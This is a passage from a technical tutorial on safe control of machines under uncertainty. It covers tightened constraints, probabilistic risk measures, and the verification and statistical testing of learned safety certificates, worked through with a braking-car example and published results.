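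The tests produced no constraint violations, but they offer limited support for the theory because the researchers built each initial model around the true dynamics, which ensured that the model contained them. On a real machine, a designer might start from plausible ranges for mass and friction, or from a statistical model fitted to earlier data. If the true dynamics lie outside the resulting set, the guarantee fails unless the model's safety estimates are still conservative. The algorithm also has to visit every pair, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs. The paper proposes neural networks for larger systems but doesn't test them.

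### Tightening the constraint by the prediction error

A cheaper way to allow for uncertainty is to predict a single trajectory and keep it away from the limit by at least the possible prediction error. This is the idea of tube-based control, in which the "tube" contains every trajectory the real machine might follow. If the error after t steps is at most eₜ, and h changes by at most as much as the state, the tightened requirement is:

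h(x̂ₜ) ≤ −eₜ at every predicted state x̂ₜ

The difficulty is that the margins can grow. Suppose the model is wrong by at most e at each step, and the dynamics multiply an existing error by at most L. Then eₜ₊₁ = L·eₜ + e, which gives eₜ = e(1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹). For an error of 1 cm per step:

| L | Margin after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 8.8 cm | 9.9 cm |
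| 1 | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 57.3 cm | 11.6 m |

The margin stays bounded over an infinite future only if L < 1. With L = 1, a car braking from 10 m/s needs 10 cm of extra room because it stops after ten steps, but a machine that never stops would eventually need more room than it has. Some designs avoid this growth by using feedback that provably pulls neighbouring trajectories together.

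In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) point out that such proofs are hard to get for learned models that take a history of past measurements as input. Each step copies most of the history unchanged, so errors in the copied part don't shrink. They therefore measure the errors instead of bounding them. Their controller sets the thermostats of a simulated four-storey building and must keep every room between 19 and 24 °C while minimising the cost of electricity. They run the learned model forward on recorded data and note the largest temperature error at each look-ahead step. With 99 recorded runs and a permitted error rate of 10%, the margin for a step is the 90th smallest error at that step. A margin above 2.5 °C at each limit would leave no permitted temperature, and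 longer horizons make this more likely.

A neural policy then learns to satisfy the tightened limits over the whole horizon. In a stress test, tightening eliminated temperature violations for both learned controllers and cut them by 99.4% for a conventional predictive controller. Training the model and policy together, instead of fixing the model first, reduced the average first-step margin by 31% and raised the median certified probability of meeting the limits from 0 to 0.814.

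That probability covers only the next 15-minute action. If each step could fail with a probability of up to 18.6%, the summed risk would exceed 100% after six steps, or an hour and a half, leaving no guarantee. The certificate is also valid only if the recorded errors are representative of those in later use. They can stop being representative if a new policy takes the building into conditions that the old controller avoided.

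A safety filter can use a measured margin too. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, add to the barrier inequality a margin ρ, a high quantile of the model's error on separate data. With the signs used here, the inequality becomes:

B(x') ≤ (1 − α)B(x) − ρ

For the braking car, full braking leaves B unchanged, so this inequality has a solution only if the car's safety margin is at least ρ/α. With ρ = 5 cm and α = 0.1, the margin must be at least half a metre, ten times the error it is meant to cover. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests, the filter prevented all violations in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. It was less effective on simulated legged robots, where the measured errors were large and the inequality often had no solution.

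### When certainty is out of reach

Some disturbances have no useful upper limit. The normal distribution, a common model of noise, gives some probability to arbitrarily strong gusts of wind. If a strong enough gust could push the machine past its limit from any state, the worst-case function is positive everywhere and certifies no state as safe.

If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its limit at each step, independently of the past, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. At ten steps per second, this is about 3.5% after an hour, 58% after a day and practically 100% after a year. Keeping the risk below 1% for a year would require a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per step. Over an infinite future, any constant nonzero risk per step makes a violation certain.

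The total risk can stay small only if the risk per step falls quickly enough. A car that has stopped short of the obstacle, for example, faces no further risk from its brakes. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) show that this is possible even with unbounded noise. Their example is a machine whose expected squared distance from its target shrinks at every step, which can happen if the noise weakens near the target. Suppose the expected squared distance falls by 10% per step, the machine starts 0.1 m from the target, and violations can occur only at least 1 m from the target. The chance of a violation at step t is then at most 0.01 × 0.9ᵗ, and these chances add up to at most 0.1 over all time.

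### What a probability limit covers

Designers limit risk using several measures, which can give very different results for the same machine. A per-step constraint limits the chance of a violation at the next step, given the current state. A joint constraint limits the chance that any violation ever occurs. A discounted constraint limits E[γᴺ], the expected value of the constraint decay function, so later violations count for less. The next table applies these measures to the machine with a one-in-a-million risk per step, assuming that each violation lasts one step and the machine then keeps running.

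| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a violation at the next step | 0.000001 |
| Probability of any violation within an hour | 0.035 |
| Probability of any violation ever | 1 |
| Discounted probability, γ = 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Expected discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Expected number of violations in a year | 315 |

The discounted probability is tiny because a discount factor of 0.99 acts like a 1% chance of the run ending at each step. The average run then lasts only about 100 steps, or ten seconds. A designer who requires a discounted probability below 0.001 would accept this machine, even though it is certain to fail eventually.

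Without discounting, limiting the expected number of violating steps to 0.1 also limits the joint probability of any violation to 0.1, since every run with a violation has at least one such step. But the limit can be much stricter than intended. If a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a forbidden area for 1,000 steps, the expected number of violating steps is 10, even though 99% of runs are safe.

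The safety critics mentioned earlier estimate this kind of probability. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) is a well-known early example. According to Yang and colleagues, it trains a network on previously collected data to approximate the safe zone, then uses the network to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy. They consider this more flexible than hand-designed constraints but note that it depends on how well the data cover the possible situations, and good coverage is hard to ensure when failures are dangerous.

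For random dynamics, a discounted safety critic can use the recursion of the constraint decay function with an average over next states:

F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γE[F(x')]

Suppose one car in ten has brakes that deliver only 8 m/s², and the controller has no information about which ones. If they brake fully from 10 m/s with 6 m left, these cars crash at step 9 and the others stop safely. The critic's value is 0.1 × 0.914, or about 0.091, so the state passes a threshold of 0.1. The worst-case function gives 0.914, so the state fails.

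### Limiting the risk over all time

To enforce a joint constraint, engineers have traditionally used Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step. Splitting a total risk of 10% equally over 30 steps allows about 0.33% per step. This is safe but often too strict, because the sum can count the same failure several times. If a vehicle has a 5% chance of entering a forbidden area and takes four steps to cross it, the step risks add up to 20%, although the chance of a violation is only 5%. With infinitely many steps, an equal share of the permitted risk is zero.

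Cordiano and colleagues avoid this by counting only the first violation. They add a variable ξ to the state, which is 1 until the constraint fails and 0 from then on. A second variable, ψ, equals 1 only at the step where ξ drops to 0. No run can have two first violations, so the probabilities add up exactly:

P(any violation) = E[ψ₀ + ψ₁ + ψ₂ + …] ≤ ε

Here ε is the permitted risk. The constraint is now a sum over steps, which reinforcement learning can handle. A third variable stores γᵗ because the method discounts the task's cost but not the risk.

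The program then puts a penalty λ on the first violation and adjusts λ as the earlier Lagrangian methods adjust their multipliers. For each λ, it finds the policy that minimizes the sum of discounted cost and λ-weighted risk. Because the risk is not discounted, the recursion is no longer a contraction, but it still converges in theory because the program's estimates start from zero and can only rise.

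The theory requires a known model of the dynamics and the noise, continuous dynamics, a bounded cost, and closed and bounded sets of permitted states and actions. The next state must also have zero probability of landing on the boundary of the permitted region. The penalty on risk gives the best achievable cost only if there is some room around the risk limit.

The paper also claims that the process converges to a policy that is optimal and within the risk limit, without choosing between policies at random. The proof assumes that the risks of the successive policies converge, but they may not. Suppose there are two routes, a short one with a cost of 500 and a 20% risk, and a long one with a cost of 600 and no risk, and the risk limit ε is 10%. Choosing each route half the time has a risk of exactly 10% and a cost of 550. A policy that always takes the same route has to take the long one to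 stay within the limit, at a cost of 600. As λ moves above and below 500, the program keeps switching between the two routes.

In the paper's example, a simulated unicycle has to reach a target on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. It moves 0.8 units per step, and random disturbances shift it by up to 0.3 units along each axis. The permitted risk of ever hitting the obstacle is 10%. The comparison method is a predictive controller that looks six steps ahead and must avoid the obstacle under 25 randomly drawn disturbance sequences.

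| | Learned policy | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that hit the obstacle | 4.5% | 17% |
| Average cost | 528.3 | 672.0 |
| Average time per decision | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

These figures come from 200 runs of 30 steps each, so they don't test the infinite horizon directly. By the end of a run, though, the unicycle is close to its target and well away from the obstacle. The predictive controller was at a disadvantage because, as Cordiano and colleagues acknowledge, 25 sequences were too few to meet the risk limit and the solver often ran out of time near the obstacle.

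Part of the learned policy's lower cost comes from how the constraint counts violations. After the first violation, ψ stays at zero, so avoiding the obstacle no longer helps satisfy the constraint, and the policy takes the lowest-cost path through it. This makes sense if the first contact ends the mission. If the vehicle can survive a light touch, the designer would need a different constraint to make it back away.

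The result also varies with the starting point. In a wider test with 500 runs from each of 185 positions, the measured risk stayed within 10% at 168 of them. It was between 10% and 20% at 11 positions and between 20% and 71% at the remaining six. Cordiano and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned function or too little training data may be responsible, and recommend more samples near the obstacle.

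## Checking that a learned certificate holds

A trained network only approximates F, so its region F(x) ≤ 0 may contain unsafe states even when the training error is tiny. Before relying on the region, an engineer can either prove that every state in it is safe or test random states and bound the chance of failure. A proof needs to check only one time step to cover all future time, but it must check that step from every state in the region.

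### Two conditions on a single step

Take any candidate F and any policy π, and let x' = f(x, π(x)) be the next state. The policy keeps the machine safe forever from every state in the region if two conditions hold at every state:

- Constraint condition: if F(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- Invariance condition: if F(x) ≤ 0, then F(x') ≤ 0.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine starts at x₀ with F(x₀) ≤ 0. The invariance condition gives F(x₁) ≤ 0, and applying it again at x₁ gives F(x₂) ≤ 0. Repeating this step gives F(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, so the constraint condition gives h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every step.

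The argument holds however F was obtained, so F does not have to satisfy the recursion that the program used to learn it. This matters because, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, it is almost impossible to prove that a neural network satisfies an equation exactly. The two inequalities can hold even if F satisfies the recursion only approximately. Although F began as an aggregate over trajectories, it can therefore be checked in the same way as a barrier function, by verifying that it defines an invariant set.

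Yang, Hu and colleagues describe the conditions as necessary and sufficient. That is true of a policy's complete safe set, but a smaller set of safe states can fail the invariance condition. For example, the state at 6 m and 10 m/s is safe under full braking, but a set containing only that state fails because the next state, at 5 m and 9 m/s, lies outside it. A failed check means the proof does not work for this F, but it doesn't always mean a crash will follow.

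The check also detects a tolerance that is too loose, such as the earlier threshold of 0.1 on the constraint decay function with γ = 0.99. A state 230 steps before a violation has a value of 0.0991 and passes, but the next state's value is 0.1001, which exceeds the threshold. The invariance condition therefore fails at the first state, even if the network has learned the function perfectly.

In practice, a proof covers a box of states, such as distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 10 m/s. The induction then also requires that no step leads from the certified region out of the box. The car meets this requirement because braking never increases its distance or speed, and no certified state has a negative distance.

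### A braking certificate that fails and one that holds

The tutorial's closed form for the braking car, F(x) = −d + v²/20, passes the constraint condition, since F(x) ≤ 0 requires d to be at least v²/20 and therefore at least zero. To check the invariance condition, let the policy be full braking until the car stops. At speeds of 1 m/s or more, the next value is:

F(x') = −(d − 0.1v) + (v − 1)²/20 = F(x) + 0.05

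Full braking raises F by 0.05 at every step, so a car that starts just inside the region drifts out of it:

| Step | Distance | Speed | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 m | 10 m/s | −0.20 |
| 1 | 4.2 m | 9 m/s | −0.15 |
| 2 | 3.3 m | 8 m/s | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2.5 m | 7 m/s | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1.8 m | 6 m/s | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.2 m | 5 m/s | 0.05 |

The invariance condition fails at 1.8 m and 6 m/s, five steps before the car passes the obstacle. A program can find the fault by computing only one step from this state.

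The same program would find no violation at 5.2 m and 10 m/s, where F goes from −0.20 to −0.15, even though the car is certain to crash. Only a thin band of states along the edge of the region fails the condition. In the earlier square of area 100, the band has an area of about 0.48, or 0.6% of the region, while the states that lead to a crash make up about 3%. Every trajectory that starts in the region and crashes must pass through the band, so showing that no such band exists is enough to rule out crashes from the region. But a random search can easily miss a band this thin. If it tests a hundred random states from the region, there is about a 56% chance that all of them fall outside the band.

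Adding a term in v repairs the certificate:

F(x) = −d + v²/20 + v/10

Full braking now lowers F by 0.05 per step at speeds of 1 m/s or more. Below 1 m/s, the car stops within one step and F falls by v²/20. Both conditions therefore hold, and every state in the region is safe forever. At 10 m/s, the certificate requires 6 m of road, although the car needs only 5.5 m. The certificate covers about 78.3 of the 80.8 units of the maximal safe set.

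This F does not satisfy the recursion for the reachability function. At 6 m and 10 m/s, F is 0, while the recursion's right-hand side, max{h(x), F(x')}, is −0.05. This difference allows the invariance condition to hold despite small errors in the model. At speeds up to 10 m/s, the condition still holds if full braking delivers only 9.51 m/s² instead of 10. It fails with the worn brakes of the previous section, which may deliver only 8 m/s².

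### Covering every state

For the car, a few lines of algebra show that the certificate holds. A neural network has no convenient formula, so a program has to rule out counterexamples over a continuous range of states.

Checking a grid of points is not enough by itself. The function F = −d + v(v + 1)/20 gives the exact stopping distance at whole-number speeds and passes both conditions there, but it fails at the speeds in between. A car 4.99 m from the obstacle at 9.5 m/s has F = −0.0025, and F stays at that value until the car is 4 cm away at 0.5 m/s. The next step covers 5 cm, so the car ends 1 cm past the obstacle.

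A Lipschitz bound limits how much F can change over a given distance, so checks at grid points can also cover the states between them. For the repaired certificate, a change of up to r metres in distance and r m/s in speed changes F by at most 2.1r. The same bound holds for F(x') at speeds of 1 m/s or more. A grid cell that contains certified states may therefore have F as high as 2.1r at its centre. One step lowers this to 2.1r − 0.05, and the next value elsewhere in the cell can be up to 2.1r higher. The invariance condition therefore holds throughout the cell if 4.2r ≤ 0.05, which allows grid points about 2.4 cm and 0.024 m/s apart.

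That makes about 159,000 cells for the car. With the same number of points per axis, six state variables would need more than 10¹⁵ cells. The calculation also relies on the fall of 0.05 per step. Below 1 m/s that fall shrinks towards zero, which would require an ever finer grid, so an engineer has to check that region by algebra. The exact stopping distance leaves no slack anywhere on its boundary, so no grid of this kind can certify it. The repaired function is easy to check because it gives up 2.4 units of safe area.

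Branch-and-bound methods use large boxes where they can and small ones only where they must. For each box, the program computes bounds on F(x) and F(x'). Here are three boxes for the repaired certificate under full braking:

| Distances | Speeds | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 m | 8 to 9 m/s | F(x') is at most −2.1 | Condition holds in the whole box |
| 3 to 4 m | 9 to 10 m/s | F(x) is at least 0.95 | No certified states, nothing to check |
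| 5 to 7 m | 9 to 10 m/s | F(x') is at most 0.95 | Undecided, so the program splits the box |

After the split, the part from 6 to 7 m and 9 to 9.5 m/s passes, with F(x') at most about −0.59. The parts near the boundary need further splits. For a neural network, the program computes these bounds by passing the whole box through the layers one at a time. Linear bound propagation encloses each layer's output between two linear functions of the input, which gives tighter limits than separate ranges for each variable. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies this method to learned barrier functions.

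A satisfiability solver works on formulas instead. It either finds a state with F(x) ≤ 0 and F(x') > 0 or proves that none exists. For the tutorial's closed form, it could return the state with the car at 1.8 m and 6 m/s.

Yang, Hu and colleagues translate the question into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is linear once it is fixed as on or off, and a 0-1 variable records which. The solver fixes some of these variables, computes bounds for the remaining problem, and discards combinations that cannot contain a counterexample.

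The number of possible on-off patterns limits the method. The value network has 64 units across two hidden layers, and the invariance condition uses it twice, for F(x) and for F(x'). If another network of the same size predicts the next state, the problem has at least 192 units and in principle 2¹⁹² patterns. Only a small fraction of these occur, but the search can still take hours.

Standard solvers also cannot handle the strict inequality F(x') > 0, so the program searches for states where F(x') ≥ 0 instead. This can produce a false alarm at a state where F(x) and F(x') are both zero. Yang, Hu and colleagues consider such states rare and note that using a slightly smaller region usually avoids them. But for the braking car's exact stopping distance, such states make up most of the boundary, which is another reason to leave some slack.

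### Retraining on counterexamples

When a check fails, the counterexample shows where the network is wrong. A common scheme adds it to the training data, retrains the network and runs the check again, repeating this until no counterexample remains. The solver finds only one counterexample at a time, though, and a freshly trained network may have thousands. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore put a cheaper search between training and proof:

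1. Pre-training fits the network to Fisac's discounted recursion with γ = 0.9, a setting that favours accepting unsafe states.
2. Adversarial training searches for counterexamples from 1,000 starting states at a time and corrects the network at the states it finds.
3. When this search repeatedly finds nothing, the solver tries to prove both conditions. If it finds another counterexample, the program returns to step 2.

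The search in step 2 moves each state in the direction that increases F(x') fastest while keeping F(x) ≤ 0. Because F(x) and F(x') usually increase in nearly the same direction, the search soon reaches the edge of the region and stalls. Turning the search to follow the edge, where most counterexamples lie, fixes this. On a six-variable robot arm, the new search needed about 25,000 rounds of retraining, while two older searches had not succeeded by the limit of 100,000 rounds.

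Retraining can also shrink the region too far. For a counterexample to the invariance condition, the program reduces the difference F(x') − F(x), and it can do this by raising F at both states, which can remove safe states from the region. An empty region satisfies both conditions because no state has F(x) ≤ 0, but it is useless. Without protection against this, the robot arm's region became empty.

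An invariant set remains valid if the program adds a state that satisfies the constraint and that the policy takes into the set in one step. The program looks for such states outside the set and lowers F there. At 10 m/s, applying this rule exactly to the repaired braking certificate would first add cars between 5.95 and 6 m from the obstacle, because one step of the policy lowers F by 0.05. After ten rounds, the boundary at that speed would reach its exact value of 5.5 m. When F is a network, lowering it at one state also changes it at neighbouring states, so the program requires a small margin before accepting a state and repeats the proof afterwards.

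### Nine verified tasks

Yang, Hu and colleagues obtained a verified function for all nine of their test tasks using an ordinary eight-core processor. The last column gives the share of the policy's own safe states that the verified region contains.

| Task | State variables | Retraining | Proof attempts | Final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 1 | 0.5 s | 94.0% |
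| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 1 | 3.9 s | 96.2% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 1 | 11.6 s | 91.1% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 4 | 1.4 s | 75.0% |
| Planar quadrotor | 4 | 55 s | 1 | 2.9 s | 90.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 83 s | 1 | 171.5 s | 40.4% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 4 | 48.2 s | 59.4% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 2 | 311.9 s | 87.2% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 15 | 5.5 s | 40.3% |

The double integrator is a mass on a line whose position must stay between two limits, so it closely resembles the braking car. Its learned region was larger than the true safe set before retraining, with counterexamples all along the edge, and slightly smaller afterwards.

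The time for the final proof depends on more than the number of state variables. The proof took 5.5 seconds for the robot arm, which has the most variables but linear dynamics. It took almost three minutes for the pole on a cart, which has fewer variables but nonlinear dynamics that had to be represented by a second network.

Much of the verification speed comes from how the networks were trained. A penalty during pre-training discourages ReLU units from switching on or off between neighbouring states, so the network has fewer linear pieces. The penalty cut the number of pieces to about a fifth in the dynamics networks and about a quarter in the value networks. Without it, verification for the quadrotor exceeded a two-hour limit, whereas with it the final proof took 2.9 seconds.

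The robot dog example shows why verification matters. In 2024, He et al. trained a reachability network for the robot without proving it correct, and used it as a safety filter on the physical robot. In a simulated run that ended in a collision, their network gave a negative value at the start, wrongly marking the state as safe. The verified network gave positive (unsafe) values along the whole path.

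The coverage figures are shares of the policy's own safe states. For eight of the tasks, the policy was a simple linear controller with limits on its actions, so 94% of its safe states may be a smaller share of the maximal safe set. The researchers estimated coverage by simulating random states for 100 steps each. The proof doesn't depend on these estimates, but it does depend on the model. Where the dynamics or the constraint was nonlinear, the solver used networks fitted to them, and the proof did not allow for the fitting error. If that error had a known bound, the solver could treat it as another unknown and search for a state and an error that together break the condition.

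The process can also fail if the search keeps finding counterexamples or misses ones that the solver finds, if the proof runs out of time, or if the region disappears. According to Yang, Hu and colleagues, most earlier methods for training verified certificates handled fewer than four state variables, except on special systems, so six is an advance. It is still far below the 80 that unverified neural solvers have reached.

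### Proving a limit on the error

The two conditions apply only to the final region. Another approach is to prove a limit on how much the network can differ from the true reachability function, then shift the boundary by that limit.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training a network and using a satisfiability solver to search for a state and time where the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, or its boundary condition, by more than a set amount. If the solver finds one, training continues. If it proves that none exists, the error bound holds over the whole continuous domain and gives two regions, one guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and one guaranteed to lie inside it. The method requires heavy computation.

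Givens and colleagues give a simple rule for such a shift. If the network's residual is at most δ on the dangerous side everywhere and the function covers a time T, then, with the signs used here, requiring F(x) ≤ −δT instead of F(x) ≤ 0 excludes every unsafe state. For a network that covers one second of braking with a residual of up to 0.2 m/s, the threshold would be −0.2 m. If their training method achieves its cautious margin ε everywhere, the certificate also tolerates some model error. At 10 m/s, the slope of v²/20 with respect to speed is 1 s, so a margin of 0.1 m/s would allow for brakes 0.1 m/s² weaker than expected. But their check samples only some states, whereas the solver in *CARe* also checks the states in between.

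Loose bounds can make a check fail even when the certificate is valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) addresses this with a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU network certificate to be valid, and an algorithm that can prove or refute that validity.

A proof also applies only to the task it was made for, so moving an obstacle may invalidate it. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) therefore makes the obstacles, modelled as discs, an input to the function. If there are too many discs, the program can replace two with one that covers both. This can only reduce the safety margin at each state, so it may exclude safe states but never admits unsafe ones.

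### Testing random states

An engineer can use statistical tests to bound p, the probability that a run from a random starting state fails. The engineer draws starting states at random, runs the controller from each one and counts the failures. This requires no access to the network's internals, and the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

Suppose p is greater than 0.001. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is then less than 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one in a million at:

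n = ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.999) ≈ 13,800

After about 13,800 runs without a failure, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the failure rate p is at most 0.001. The confidence is a property of the test, which a system with a higher failure rate would pass less than once in a million attempts.

Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool. It says that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by ε or more with a probability of at most e^(−2nε²). For the same guarantee after zero failures, it requires:

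n = ln(10⁶)/(2 × 0.001²) ≈ 6.9 million

The inequality requires 500 times as many runs because it must also hold for systems that fail half the time, whose observed failure rates vary much more. For rare failures, the exact binomial formula requires far fewer runs, and it can still be used if one or two runs fail. With one failure, about 16,700 runs are enough.

These calculations require the engineer to fix the number of runs and the number of failures allowed in advance. If a run fails and the network is retrained on it, the old runs no longer count as independent evidence, and the test has to start again with fresh samples.

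Scenario optimisation uses test results to choose the threshold. For the braking car with F(x) = −d + v²/20, the engineer could draw 13,800 random states with speeds up to 10 m/s, run full braking from each, and set the threshold just below the lowest F among the states that crashed. With the same confidence as before, the probability of drawing a state that passes the threshold and still crashes is at most 0.001. The threshold would be near −0.5, the value of F at 5.5 m and 10 m/s. At these speeds, every state with F ≤ −0.5 is safe. Testing can support this region, but the two conditions cannot prove it safe, because even full braking raises F by 0.05 per step, which violates the invariance condition.

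The 0.001 is a share of all the states drawn. If only 1% of them pass the threshold, up to a tenth of the accepted states could be unsafe. To bound the failure rate within the certified set, the engineer has to draw the test states from that set.

Conformal prediction ranks runs by an error score. Suppose an engineer scores 999 runs and takes the worst score as the limit. If the next run comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to be the worst, so the next one exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 0.001. This probability is an average over all the sets of 999 runs the engineer might have drawn. There is up to a 37% chance (0.999⁹⁹⁹) that the engineer drew a set for which the true rate is above 0.001. Reducing that chance to one in a million again takes about 13,800 runs. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal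 Prediction* (2023) applies both methods to learned reachability functions.

### What a finite run can settle

The system must stay safe for all future time, but a test run can only check a finite period. The drone from an earlier section, whose battery runs out after 30 seconds, would pass a 20-second test every time.

As with the simulated backup manoeuvres described earlier, a finite run can establish safety for all future time if it ends in a known invariant set, such as a standstill short of the obstacle. Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie use this idea in *Learning Constrained Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees*. They train a neural policy by simulating it over a fixed number of steps and adjusting its parameters to reduce the control objective and constraint violations. In their test, a run succeeds only if every state and action stays within its limits and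 the final state lies in an invariant terminal set. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower bound on the probability of success from the share of successful runs.

The terminal set is invariant under a simple feedback law that the designer derives from a linear approximation of the machine, but a neural policy may behave differently there. A successful run implies lasting safety only if the set lies within the constraints and either the simple law takes over on arrival or a proof shows that the neural policy also keeps the machine in the set.

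### Why a low failure rate does not protect each state

A failure probability of 0.001 is an average over the test distribution. It could mean that every starting state fails once in a thousand runs, or that one starting state in a thousand fails every time. With deterministic dynamics, only the second case is possible, because each starting state always leads to the same result. A machine that keeps starting from one of those states will fail every time.

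A controller can also steer the machine towards the states where the certificate is wrong. In the earlier example of the braking car with the false certificate −d + v²/20, a test that draws states evenly from the certified region and brakes fully from each one ends in a crash in about 3% of runs. Suppose the same function is used as a safety filter for a policy that always proposes coasting. The filter permits coasting until the car is at or next to the edge of the region, where every moving car is already too close to stop. From 8 m and 10 m/s, for example, the car coasts to 5 m, brakes fully and hits the obstacle at 3 m/s. The car crashes from practically every starting point, so the failure rate in use is nearly 100%.

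Testing the complete controller with the filter in place, from realistic starting states, would reveal this immediately. But the result would apply only to starting states like those tested, and the risk can vary widely between starting positions, as it did for the unicycle in the previous section.

The filter in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* simulates its backup policy from the machine's actual state at each decision, so it does not rely on averages. The simulation must end in a small invariant set. To prove that the set is invariant, the designer uses linear feedback around a resting point and a quadratic function that never increases under this feedback, and makes the set small enough to stay within every limit.
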